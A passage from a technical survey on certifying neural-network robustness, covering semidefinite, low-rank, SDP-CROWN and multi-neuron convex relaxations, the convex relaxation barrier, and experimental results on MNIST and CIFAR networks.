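The quadratic-ReLU SDP certified networks that the LP could not, but each solve took about 25 minutes on a small network. The SDP's variable is a matrix with one row and one column for each input, each hidden neuron and the constant 1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a network with only 200 hidden neurons needs a matrix with about a million entries. This is close to the limit of MOSEK, a leading commercial solver, according to *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022).

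Such solvers use interior-point methods, which follow a path through the inside of the feasible set and solve a system of linear equations at each step. With $n$ neurons, a step takes time roughly proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time per step by about eight. In the worst case, the total time grows like $n^6$ and the memory like $n^4$. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) puts the memory for a network of 10,000 neurons at about 10 petabytes.

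### Deep networks without an interior

Another obstacle besides size is that an interior-point method needs the SDP to be strictly feasible, which means that some matrix satisfies the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that the SDPs for deep networks often have no such matrix.

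The smallest eigenvalue of a positive semidefinite matrix is at most its smallest diagonal entry, and the diagonal holds the squares of the neurons' outputs. If the upper bound on a neuron's output is zero, its diagonal entry is zero and so is the smallest eigenvalue. Verifiers delete such neurons in advance. But a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.01x)$ for $|x| \le 1$ has a diagonal entry of at most $0.0001$, so one neuron with small weights can leave the feasible set with almost no interior. Deeper networks have more neurons, so they are more likely to contain such a neuron.

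Ueda and colleagues measured the effect on networks with 20 neurons per layer, using MNIST images shrunk to $5\times5$ pixels and 512-bit arithmetic. For each problem, they computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue can take. This value averaged about $2\times10^{-5}$ for two layers and $4\times10^{-9}$ for eight, and with ten or more it was zero up to rounding. The solver finished 98% of the problems with eight layers, 18% of those with ten and none of those with sixteen.

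An interior-point solver stops when its primal and dual values agree. Without strict feasibility, the two values may never meet, as in the earlier example of a line segment described by a cone, and rounding errors grow. Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies on full-size MNIST images with ordinary precision:

- Allow a small error $\varepsilon$ in the equation $h(h-z)=0$.
- Relax the ReLU to a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs.
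- Rescale the matrix variable.
- Rescale the network's weights.
- Delete the range constraints on the hidden neurons.

For ten layers, the original SDP succeeded on 14% of the problems, while the first and last remedies succeeded on all of them. For sixteen layers, their success rates were 24% and 66%. The other three remedies helped little and solved no problems with twelve or more layers.

Deleting the ranges barely changed the bounds in these tests, but the comparison covers only problems that every method could solve, on networks with narrow layers. Raghunathan and colleagues had found the ranges essential on wider networks.

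### A valid bound from any multipliers

Because a certificate does not require an optimal solution, Dathathri and colleagues work only with the dual of the SDP and improve its multipliers with gradient steps.

Let $y$ list the constant 1 and all the inputs and neuron outputs, rescaled so that each lies between $-1$ and $1$. Attaching multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$ to the quadratic constraints that describe the network bounds the largest violation, $-m$, by the maximum of $c(\lambda) + \tfrac12 y^\top M(\lambda)y$. The number $c(\lambda)$ and the symmetric matrix $M(\lambda)$ are both affine in $\lambda$. For any vector $\kappa \ge 0$, let $s$ be the size of the most negative eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M(\lambda)$, or zero if there is none. Then

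$$-m \;\le\; c(\lambda) + \tfrac12\sum_i(\kappa_i + s).$$

The term $s$ is the same eigenvalue correction that Raghunathan and colleagues used in the dual of the gradient SDP, with $\kappa$ in place of $c$. The best choice of $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ gives exactly the value of the quadratic-ReLU SDP.

The following example shows the correction at work. To bound a single variable $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, take $y = (1,x)$, $c = 0$ and

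$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

so that $\tfrac12 y^\top My = x$. The choice $\kappa = (1,1)$ needs no correction and proves $x \le 1$. With $\kappa = (0.5, 1)$, the uncorrected sum would claim that $x \le 0.75$, which is false. The eigenvalue correction is $s \approx 0.28$, and it raises the bound to a valid $1.03$.

The Lanczos algorithm finds an extreme eigenvector of $M(\lambda)$ from products of the matrix with vectors, so the computer never has to store the matrix, and memory grows only linearly with the number of neurons. Each product takes about as much work as a few forward and backward passes through the network. But Lanczos is approximate, and underestimating $s$ would invalidate the certificate, so Dathathri and colleagues compute the final eigenvalue with a standard full decomposition. On a large convolutional network this takes five minutes, compared with 0.2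 seconds for a Lanczos step.

They tested 500 images per network, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. On an MNIST network with about 10,000 neurons that had been trained only against attacks, they certified 87.8% of the images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The LP certified 0.4%, and 95.2% survived a PGD attack. Their largest networks had 20,000 neurons and two million parameters. On one of these, a CIFAR-10 network, they certified 32.8% at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, while the LP certified 2.2% and 64.0% survived attack. Certifying one image could take up to three hours on a graphics card. The gap between the share of images certified and the share that survived attack widened with the size of the network, and they report that it widened further in preliminary tests on larger ones.

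They also certified 91.0% of the images on the attack-trained MNIST network, where Raghunathan and colleagues had certified 82%, and 93.4% survived an attack. Most of the gain came from computing the neurons' ranges with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic, which is further evidence against deleting the ranges whenever a solver performs poorly.

### Vectors with only a few dimensions

The SDP replaces each variable with a vector that can have as many dimensions as the matrix $P$ has rows. Chiu and Zhang limit the vectors to $r$ dimensions by writing $P = UU^\top$, where $U$ has one row per variable and $r$ columns, and optimizing over $U$. Setting $r = 1$ makes the vectors ordinary numbers and recovers the original problem, while setting $r$ to the number of rows gives the full SDP. In the running example, the SDP's optimal vectors all lie in a plane, so $r = 2$ is enough to reach its value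 of $0.086$.

The difficulty is that the problem in $U$ is nonconvex. A local solver may stop at a point where the margin is higher than the relaxation's true minimum, so the value it reports proves nothing. The multipliers it returns do prove something, because the problems for all values of $r$ have the same convex dual. Chiu and Zhang set any negative multipliers of inequality constraints to zero and form the dual's slack matrix $S$, which would be positive semidefinite if the multipliers were feasible. If $z_0$ is the dual objective and $R^2$ is an upper bound on the trace of $P$, then

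$$\min_{x} m(x) \;\ge\; z_0 + R^2\min\{0, \lambda_{\min}(S)\}.$$

A clearly negative eigenvalue indicates that the solver has not found the relaxation's optimum. The solver then uses the corresponding eigenvector to extend the vectors into one more dimension, which lowers the objective, and continues with $r+1$. The multipliers at a global optimum provably certify that it is optimal, provided that $r$ is large enough and no neuron's input is exactly zero. In the experiments $r$ never exceeded 10, although a guarantee may require $r$ to grow like $\sqrt n$.

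The MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The one trained against attacks was tested on 1,000 images with $\ell_2$ perturbations of radius 1. A PGD attack failed on 774 of them, and the low-rank method certified 762, taking 47 seconds per image on a laptop. The verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN certified 672, and the tightest LP certified 209. The attack and the low-rank method together left only 12 images undecided, though the network was very small.

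### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the full matrix and uses semidefinite duality only to tighten the linear bounds that CROWN passes backward through a network. These bounds are often very loose for $\ell_2$ perturbations because CROWN constructs them for the box around the ball. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of that box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface.

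Suppose that the inputs $z$ of a layer's ReLUs lie in a ball with center $\hat z$ and radius $\rho$. Given output weights $c$ and slopes $g$, we want the largest offset $h$ for which

$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge g^\top z + h \quad\text{throughout the ball.}$$

Chiu and colleagues derive $h$ from the dual of an SDP, but we can reach the same formula by attaching one multiplier to the ball constraint. For any $\lambda > 0$,

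$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - g^\top z \;\ge\; c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - g^\top z + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|z-\hat z\|_2^2 - \rho^2\big),$$

since the added term is never positive in the ball. The right-hand side is a sum of separate functions of the $z_i$, so we can minimize over each neuron on its own. If $z_i = t \ge 0$, the part that depends on $t$ is $(c_i - g_i - \lambda\hat z_i)t + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}t^2$. If $z_i = -t$, it is $(g_i + \lambda\hat z_i)t + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}t^2$. The smaller of the two minima is $-\phi_i^2/(2\lambda)$, with

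$$\phi_i = \min\{c_i - g_i - \lambda\hat z_i,\; g_i + \lambda\hat z_i,\; 0\}.$$

Adding everything up gives the offset

$$h(g,\lambda) = -\tfrac12\Big(\lambda\big(\rho^2 - \|\hat z\|_2^2\big) + \tfrac1\lambda\|\phi\|_2^2\Big).$$

Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune $\lambda$ by gradient ascent together with the slopes of $\alpha$-CROWN. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas an SDP adds one for every pair of neurons.

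For a ball centered at the origin, the best $\lambda$ gives $h = -\rho\|\phi\|_2$, the largest valid offset for the same slopes. The separate chords give the offset $-\rho\|\phi\|_1$. The factor $\sqrt n$ arises because the $\ell_1$ norm of a vector with $n$ entries can be up to $\sqrt n$ times its $\ell_2$ norm. Chiu and colleagues prove this improvement only for one ReLU layer and a ball centered at zero, and rely on experiments for other cases.

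The two-neuron network shows the difference. Let $(x_1,x_2)$ range over a disc of radius $\rho$ around the origin, so that the neurons' inputs $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ range over a disc of radius $\sqrt2\rho$. The chords have slope $\tfrac12$ and intercept $\rho/\sqrt2$ each, which gives

$$m \ge 2.5 - x_1 - \sqrt2\rho \ge 2.5 - 2.41\rho.$$

With the new offset, the term $\sqrt2\rho$ shrinks to $\rho$, and the bound becomes $2.5 - 2\rho$, which is the exact minimum. This bound certifies every radius below $1.25$, while the chords certify only those below about $1.04$.

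The largest test used a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and three fully connected layers, 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The perturbations had Euclidean length up to $8/255$, and the table covers the first 200 test images. The simple Lipschitz bound multiplies the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which gives an upper limit on how fast the margin can change. $\beta$-CROWN adds branching to $\alpha$-CROWN.

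| Method | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s per image |
| $\beta$-CROWN | 5.0% | 289 s per image |
| Simple Lipschitz bound | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s per image |
| Accuracy under PGD (upper bound) | 72.5% | |

The Lipschitz bound did well because Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds. This retraining also keeps the balls small as SDP-CROWN passes them from layer to layer. SDP-CROWN is less tight than a full SDP. On a small MNIST network, it certified 32.5% of the images in 2.5 seconds each, while the low-rank method certified 53% in about 20 minutes each. The low-rank method was too slow for the other networks tested.

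### Why the gain depends on the ball

If the inputs of a layer's neurons fill a box, all of them can take their worst values at once, and separate lines for each neuron lose nothing in that layer. In a ball, one neuron can reach its extreme only if the others stay at the center, and the new offset takes this into account. To use the offset against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, we would first have to enclose the box of images in a ball. With two inputs, this costs little. The square of the running example fits into a disc of radius $\sqrt2$, and the offset for that disc gives

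$$m \ge 2.5 - x_1 - \sqrt2 \ge 0.086,$$

the same value as both SDPs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the enclosing ball has radius about $55\varepsilon$ and consists mostly of images that the attacker cannot produce.

Even for $\ell_2$ attacks, the balls can become too large after the first layer. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which may be narrow in some directions. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, which does not preserve its narrowness in those directions. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted ellipsoid as an additional constraint and tunes the slopes $g$ freely. The exact dual would then require a large matrix to have no eigenvalue above a variable $\sigma$. The paper instead requires that, in each row, the diagonal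 entry plus the absolute values of the other entries, suitably scaled, not exceed $\sigma$. This condition is stronger than the exact one but easy to compute.

On the 65,000-neuron network, the new method raised certified accuracy from 63.5% to 66.5%, and to 70.5% with branching. The gain was much larger on networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at radius $32/255$, the original SDP-CROWN certified 9% of the images, while the new method certified 39.5%, or 49% with branching. The network classified 63.5% of the images correctly under a PGD attack. The construction extends to other norms, but the main experiments use $\ell_2$ balls.

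### Relaxations from 2026

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, change the relaxation itself, replacing the usual SDP with a tighter doubly nonnegative relaxation. They write each neuron's input as the difference of two nonnegative parts, at least one of which is zero. Products of these parts cannot be negative, so the relaxation requires the matrix entries representing those products to be nonnegative, as well as the matrix's eigenvalues. For the two neurons of the running example, their plot shows that the new constraints rule out some pairs of outputs that the SDP allows.

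Zhang and colleagues solve this relaxation with vectors of only two dimensions. On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the result matched the exact answer 95% of the time. Certifying the result is harder than in Chiu and Zhang's method, because the extra constraints allow more than one valid set of multipliers. The solver returns one set, which may not prove a bound that another would. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all the valid sets for the one that gives the largest minimum eigenvalue. This search is itself an SDP of the original size, so the fast solve alone does not yet make the method scale. It is also unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on large trained networks.

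The amount of computation also grows with the number of classes. A verifier normally solves one SDP for each rival class, so an image from CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, needs 99. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) combine these into a single SDP. They introduce a variable $\beta_j$ for each rival $j$, equal to 1 for the most dangerous rival and 0 for the others, and minimize $f_y - \sum_j\beta_jf_j$. The relaxation lifts the products of $\beta_j$ with the neurons in the same way as the other products. They also remove neurons that are always on, which loosens the constraints on some of the remaining products.

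On a CIFAR-100 network with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, they certified 121 of the 139 images that the network classified correctly, out of 1,000. Each image took 2,091 seconds on average, whereas an earlier SDP method needed 92,776 seconds for the single image they tried. With ten classes, the results were mixed. On an MNIST network with nine layers of up to 200 neurons, they certified 71 of 100 images and the earlier method certified 56. On one with layers half as wide, they certified 25 of 96 images, while the earlier method certified 41 and took less time.

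*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* looks for a compromise between the LP and the SDP. The paper keeps the triangles and adds variables for a few selected products, at most 32 per hidden layer in the basic setting. It then requires only small blocks of the matrix to be positive semidefinite. For a product $\eta$ of two variables whose squares are $\xi$ and $\zeta$, the condition is

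$$\begin{pmatrix}\xi&\eta\\\eta&\zeta\end{pmatrix}\succeq0, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \eta^2\le\xi\zeta,\quad \xi,\zeta\ge0,$$

which is a second-order cone constraint. The selection favors neurons with a wide input range and a strong influence on the margin.

On an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this cone relaxation certified 52.31% of the images, compared with 12.31% for the LP and 86.15% for the SDP. It took 0.31 minutes per image, while the SDP took 329 minutes. A combined method, which tried the LP first for each rival class, then the cone relaxation, and the SDP only if both failed, matched the SDP's 86.15% in 71 minutes. On CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification, the cone relaxation did at most one percentage point better than $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN and took about 305 seconds per image, compared with 120.

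The table lists the largest networks in these experiments. How large a network a method can handle depends on how tight a bound the user needs. The first-order method ran on two networks with 20,000 neurons, but of the images on which an attack failed, it certified only about half on one network and three quarters on the other.

| Method | Largest network in the experiments | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|
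| Interior-point SDP | about 1,000 neurons | $\ell_\infty$ |
| First-order dual | 20,000 neurons, 2 million parameters | $\ell_\infty$ |
| Low-rank SDP | two hidden layers of 100 neurons | $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ |
| SDP-CROWN and its 2026 extension | 65,000 neurons, 2.47 million parameters | $\ell_2$ |
| Doubly nonnegative, two-dimensional vectors | small random networks, mostly with two inputs | box |
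| One SDP for all classes | nine layers of up to 200 neurons; a fully connected CIFAR-100 network | $\ell_\infty$ |
| Sparse second-order cones | convolutional network with 1.05 million parameters | $\ell_\infty$ |

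## Can a better convex relaxation close the remaining gap?

The fastest verifiers replace each ReLU with linear bounds, which leave many robust inputs without a certificate. The triangle relaxation is the convex hull of a single ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation of that graph can be tighter. A tighter relaxation has to cover a larger piece of the network at once, such as a neuron with its inputs or several neurons together. This certifies many more inputs, but no relaxation that covers only part of the network at a time is exact for every network.

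### The layer-wise barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, put most of the linear methods into one framework. Let a neuron compute $h = \sigma(z)$ for an activation function $\sigma$ and an input $z$ between $\ell$ and $u$. A layer-wise relaxation replaces this equation with

$$\underline\sigma(z) \le h \le \overline\sigma(z),$$

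where $\underline\sigma$ is a convex function below $\sigma$ and $\overline\sigma$ is a concave function above it. The tightest choice is the largest such $\underline\sigma$ and the smallest such $\overline\sigma$. For a ReLU, this gives the triangle. Interval arithmetic, CROWN and the dual network of Wong and Kolter all use the triangle or something looser.

A verifier could solve the tightest relaxed problem or its dual. It could also take the Lagrangian dual of the original nonconvex problem, as Dvijotham and colleagues did. Salman and colleagues proved that all three give the same bound, which they call the convex relaxation barrier.

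The relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value by strong duality. Strong duality is automatic for ReLU networks because the relaxed problem is an LP. For other activation functions it has to be proved, and Slater's condition can fail. For example, a neuron with zero weights and a bias of $-1$ always has the input $-1$. If the verifier uses the loose bounds $-1$ and $1$, then $\underline\sigma$ and $\overline\sigma$ meet at the only possible input, and no point satisfies both inequalities strictly. Salman and colleagues instead assume that $\underline\sigma$ and $\overline\sigma$ have bounded slopes. Loosening the constraints slightly then lowers the optimum at most in proportion, which is enough for strong duality. By contrast, in Iancu's example of a convex problem with a duality gap, the slightest loosening of the constraint drops the optimum from 1 to 0.

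The dual of the nonconvex problem gives the same bound because it convexifies each activation separately, as it did for ReLUs. With the multipliers fixed, each neuron contributes

$$\min_{\ell \le z \le u} \; \mu z + p\,\sigma(z).$$

Suppose $p > 0$. A number $v$ is a lower bound on this minimum exactly when the line $(v - \mu z)/p$ lies on or below the graph of $\sigma$. A line satisfies this condition exactly when it lies on or below the largest convex function under the graph, so replacing $\sigma$ with that function leaves the minimum unchanged. If $p < 0$, the same reasoning applies to lines on or above the graph and the smallest concave function above it. The two duals therefore have equal values for every choice of multipliers, and their best values are equal too.

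The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and polynomial activations, as well as max pooling with non-overlapping windows. It mainly requires that no two activations in a layer share an input variable.

In the running example, the barrier is the LP's value of $-0.5$. Tuning slopes jointly, as $\alpha$-CROWN does, cannot get past the barrier if the LP also uses the best possible pre-activation bounds. For each hidden neuron, the tuned slopes give a bound no tighter than that of an LP solved for that neuron, and tighter bounds only shrink the later triangles.

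### Solving every linear program exactly

If a quickly computed dual bound fell far short of the barrier, better solvers would be worth having. To find out whether it does, Salman and colleagues solved LPs exactly for the lower and upper pre-activation bounds of every hidden neuron, and then for the margins. This took about 100 million solver runs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and more than 22 years of processor time.

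The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last two columns give certified error, first with every LP solved exactly and then with Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes. The exact verifier is a mixed-integer program with a 0-or-1 variable for each unstable neuron, which represents whether the neuron is off or on. Where the verifier reached its one-hour limit, the table gives a range for the true error.

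| Training and $\varepsilon$ | PGD error | Exact verifier | Exact LPs | Fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard, 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| PGD attacks, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| LP dual, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the second row, the exact verifier certified 65.6% of the images, while the exact LPs certified only 38.4%. At least 27% of the images are therefore robust, yet no layer-wise relaxation can certify them. In the third row, the barrier is less than three percentage points above the true error, so it matters little for a network trained on the LP dual.

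A second experiment measured the largest radius at which each method could certify an image. For MNIST networks with standard or PGD training, the smallest successful PGD attack had a radius 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. The ratio was between 1.5 and 2 on CIFAR-10, and below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained on the LP dual. For a small convolutional MNIST network with standard training, the average certified radius was $0.0150$ with fixed slopes and $0.0189$ with the exact LPs, while PGD succeeded at $0.0527$. These figures come from only ten images per data set, and part of the gap may exist because PGD missed closer adversarial images. The first experiment avoids this ambiguity because it includes an exact verifier.

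### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The triangle loses information because it depends only on the neuron's total input. In the running example, let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At the corner $(1,-1)$, the first neuron's input and output are both 0, but the triangle allows an output of 1, as it does at every point where $x_1 + x_2 = 0$.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, take the convex hull of the neuron's output as a function of all its inputs, which range over a box. This still treats one neuron at a time. In the example, $x_1 \le 1$ implies

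$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \le \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + x_2) = 1 + x_2,$$

and in the same way $h_1 \le 1 + x_1$. The triangle's chord, $h_1 \le 1 + \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$, is the average of these two inequalities and is therefore weaker. For the second neuron, the hull gives $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$ and $h_2 \le 1 + x_1$. Adding $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$ gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, so the margin is at least $0.5$. An LP with these inequalities finds the true minimum, which neither SDP reached.

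For a general neuron $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x + b)$, let $a_i$ be the end of input $i$'s interval where $w_ix_i$ is smallest, and $b_i$ the other end. For a set $I$ of inputs, let $\ell(I)$ be the neuron's input when $x_i = a_i$ for $i$ in $I$ and $x_i = b_i$ for the rest. If the neuron is unstable over the box, its upper bounds are

$$h \le \sum_{i\in I} w_i(x_i - a_i) + \ell(I)\,\frac{x_k - a_k}{b_k - a_k}$$

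for every set $I$ of inputs with nonzero weights and every further input $k$ such that $\ell(I) \ge 0$ but $\ell(I \cup \{k\}) < 0$. In the example, $I = \{2\}$ and $k = 1$ give $\ell(I) = 0$ and the bound $h_1 \le x_2 + 1$.

A neuron with 20 inputs can have up to about 1.8 million such inequalities, but a program can find the one that a given point violates most without listing them all. It sorts the inputs by $(x_i - a_i)/(b_i - a_i)$ and adds them to $I$ in increasing order until the next input, $k$, would make $\ell(I)$ negative. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to avoid the full sort, so that the time grows linearly with the number of inputs.

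They also prove that the advantage over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For instance, suppose a neuron adds up $n$ inputs, each between $-1$ and $1$, with $n$ even. If half the inputs are $1$ and half are $-1$, the sum is 0. The triangle allows an output of $n/2$ here, while the new inequalities allow only the true output, 0.

Their first algorithm is a form of bound propagation. It starts with CROWN's lines, finds the input that minimizes the resulting bound and computes the corresponding value of every neuron. If these values violate any of a neuron's new inequalities, the algorithm replaces that neuron's chord with the most violated one and propagates again. The second algorithm adds violated inequalities to the triangle LP in three rounds, as in the cutting-plane method for robust problems.

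The table gives the number of certified images among the first 1,000 test images, excluding those the network misclassifies. The first two networks are fully connected, with six layers of 100 neurons and nine layers of 200, respectively. DeepPoly gives the same bounds as CROWN, and $k$-ReLU relaxes several neurons jointly.

| Method | MNIST, 6 × 100 | MNIST, 9 × 200 | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
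|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 162 | 359 |
| Triangle LP | 201 | 307 | 242 | 373 |
| Joint inputs, propagation | 279 | 392 | 274 | 390 |
| Joint inputs, LP | 429 | 528 | 436 | 398 |
| $k$-ReLU | 441 | 506 | 347 | 399 |
| Attack failed (upper bound) | 842 | 911 | 746 | 482 |

On these networks, the propagation method certified more images than the triangle LP, so a fast algorithm can get past the barrier. It took 57 seconds per image on the 9 × 200 network, compared with 2,825 for the LP. However, the LP did better on a larger MNIST network trained for certification. The LP with joint inputs certified more than twice as many images as DeepPoly on each of the three MNIST networks in the table, but on the fully connected ones it certified fewer than 60% of the images that survived the attack.

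### A dual with exponentially many multipliers

General LP solvers are slow on this relaxation, as they were on the triangle LP, so *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) solves its dual instead. The dual has exponentially many variables because each inequality has a multiplier. But leaving out a multiplier is the same as setting it to zero, so by weak duality any small selection of multipliers still gives a valid bound.

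The Active Set method begins with the multipliers of the triangle relaxation and improves them by gradient steps. With the multipliers fixed, the inner minimization sets each variable to one end of its interval. The method then finds the inequality that this solution violates most, adds a multiplier for it and continues. Memory use grows with the number of multipliers.

A second method, Saddle Point, avoids this growth. The dual bound depends on the multipliers only through a few weighted sums for each neuron, so the method stores only those sums. Each step updates the sums as if it had moved toward a single inequality per neuron. To make this work, De Palma and colleagues cap the total size of each neuron's multipliers, and a cap that is too low loosens the bound. Both methods run on graphics cards and produce better bounds than general-purpose solvers in about a tenth of the time.

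De Palma and colleagues also found that the joint-input inequalities can do worse than the triangle if the verifier drops the pre-activation bounds. Suppose a neuron in the next layer of the running example computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 2)$. It is always off because $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, and a verifier that has already proved this bound can set the output to 0. The joint-input hull uses only the bounds of 0 and 2 on each of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so it allows an output of 1 at $h_1 = h_2 = 1$. Their relaxation therefore keeps both kinds of constraint.

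### Relaxing several neurons together

Joint inputs solved the running example, but a small change to the network defeats them. Add $x_1$ to the margin, through a neuron that is always on, and lower the constant by 1:

$$m(x) = 1.5 + x_1 - h_1 - h_2.$$

The true minimum is still $0.5$, but at the center of the square the joint-input inequalities allow $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, and the bound is $-0.5$, no better than with triangles.

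The missing information concerns the two neurons together. Their inputs $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ can each reach 2, but the pair $(z_1, z_2)$ stays in the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$. The convex hull of the possible values of $(z_1, z_2, h_1, h_2)$ satisfies

$$h_1 + h_2 \le 1 + \tfrac12(z_1 + z_2) = 1 + x_1.$$

The inequality holds on the whole square because its left side is convex, its right side is linear, and the two sides are equal at the four corners. The new margin is therefore at least $0.5$. Since $x_1 \le 1$, the same inequality also gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, which recovers the margin of $0.5$ in the original example.

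Singh and colleagues introduced multi-neuron relaxations in 2019 with $k$-ReLU, which jointly relaxes up to $k$ unstable neurons of a layer. PRIMA, by Müller and colleagues, is a later method of this kind. If $k$ covers the whole layer and the convex hull is exact, a network with one hidden layer has no gap, because its margin is a linear function of the neurons' outputs. But optimizing over such a hull amounts to exact verification, which is NP-hard even for one hidden layer, so practical methods use small groups.

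Relaxing neurons jointly does not always beat joint inputs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, written as

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Only one neuron is unstable, so $k$-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives an upper bound of $1.5$. Relating the neuron's output to $x_2$ as well gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) \le 1 - x_2$, which yields the exact bound of 1.

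Two methods from 2026 aim to gain some of this precision with less computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) add joint constraints for only a few neurons and keep separate linear bounds for the rest. They choose the neurons with heuristics that exact verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split, since those heuristics are meant to identify where separate bounds are too loose. These bounds are never looser than the separate ones. With this addition, the exact verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries on fully connected MNIST networks, and its running time fell by 17%.

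The other method is the affine-image extension of SDP-CROWN, for $\ell_2$ perturbations. Chiu and colleagues distinguish two ways bound propagation loses precision. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the possible inputs of a layer's neurons in a larger set, and functional loss comes from limiting which linear bounds the verifier can use over that set. $\alpha$-CROWN has only geometric loss. The original SDP-CROWN used a smaller set but kept $\alpha$-CROWN's family of slopes, some of which do not benefit from it. The extension reduces both losses. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty, it raised the share of images certified by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over earlier methods. With branching, the gains were 27 to 63.5 points.

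### A barrier for all layer-wise relaxations

A single hidden layer has no gap if the verifier relaxes all its neurons jointly. Mao and colleagues prove that deeper networks can still have a gap, even if the verifier computes the exact convex hull for each layer, however much computation that takes.

Their example has two inputs between $-1$ and $1$ and a first layer that computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

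The second layer computes $f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. If both first-layer neurons are on, their inputs sum to $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. The possible pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ therefore fill the triangle where $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$, plus a segment along each axis from 1 to 2. In the triangle, $f = 2 - u_1 - u_2 \ge 1$. On each segment, one coordinate is 0, so its term in $f$ equals 1 and again $f \ge 1$. The true minimum is 1.

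The pairs $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are both possible, so every convex set that contains all possible pairs also contains their midpoint $(1,1)$, where $f$ is zero. No input produces this midpoint, but a layer-wise relaxation cannot exclude it, because the second layer's relaxation has to allow every pair that the first layer's relaxation allowed. The lower bound on $f$ is therefore at most 0. If the margin is $f - 0.5$, the network is robust with a margin of at least $0.5$, but no layer-wise relaxation can prove a lower bound above $-0.5$.

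Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error arbitrarily large. This also scales the true minimum, so a large absolute error alone is not a concern, but Mao and colleagues prove that the relative error is unbounded too. They formalized their results in Lean.

A verifier could instead relax several consecutive layers together. Relaxing all the layers at once is exact, but that amounts to solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing any smaller fraction together can fail, even 99% of the layers. They insert layers between $u$ and $f$ that pass $u_1$ and $u_2$ on unchanged. When there are more of these layers than the verifier can relax together, no group it relaxes includes both $u$ and $f$, so the relaxation again allows the midpoint. A sensible verifier would delete such layers before starting, so the theorem gives little information about how often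 trained networks cause this failure. It does rule out a convex relaxation that covers only a fixed share of the layers at a time and is exact for all networks. The quadratic-ReLU SDP is not layer-wise, but it also has relaxation gaps.

### Rewriting the network

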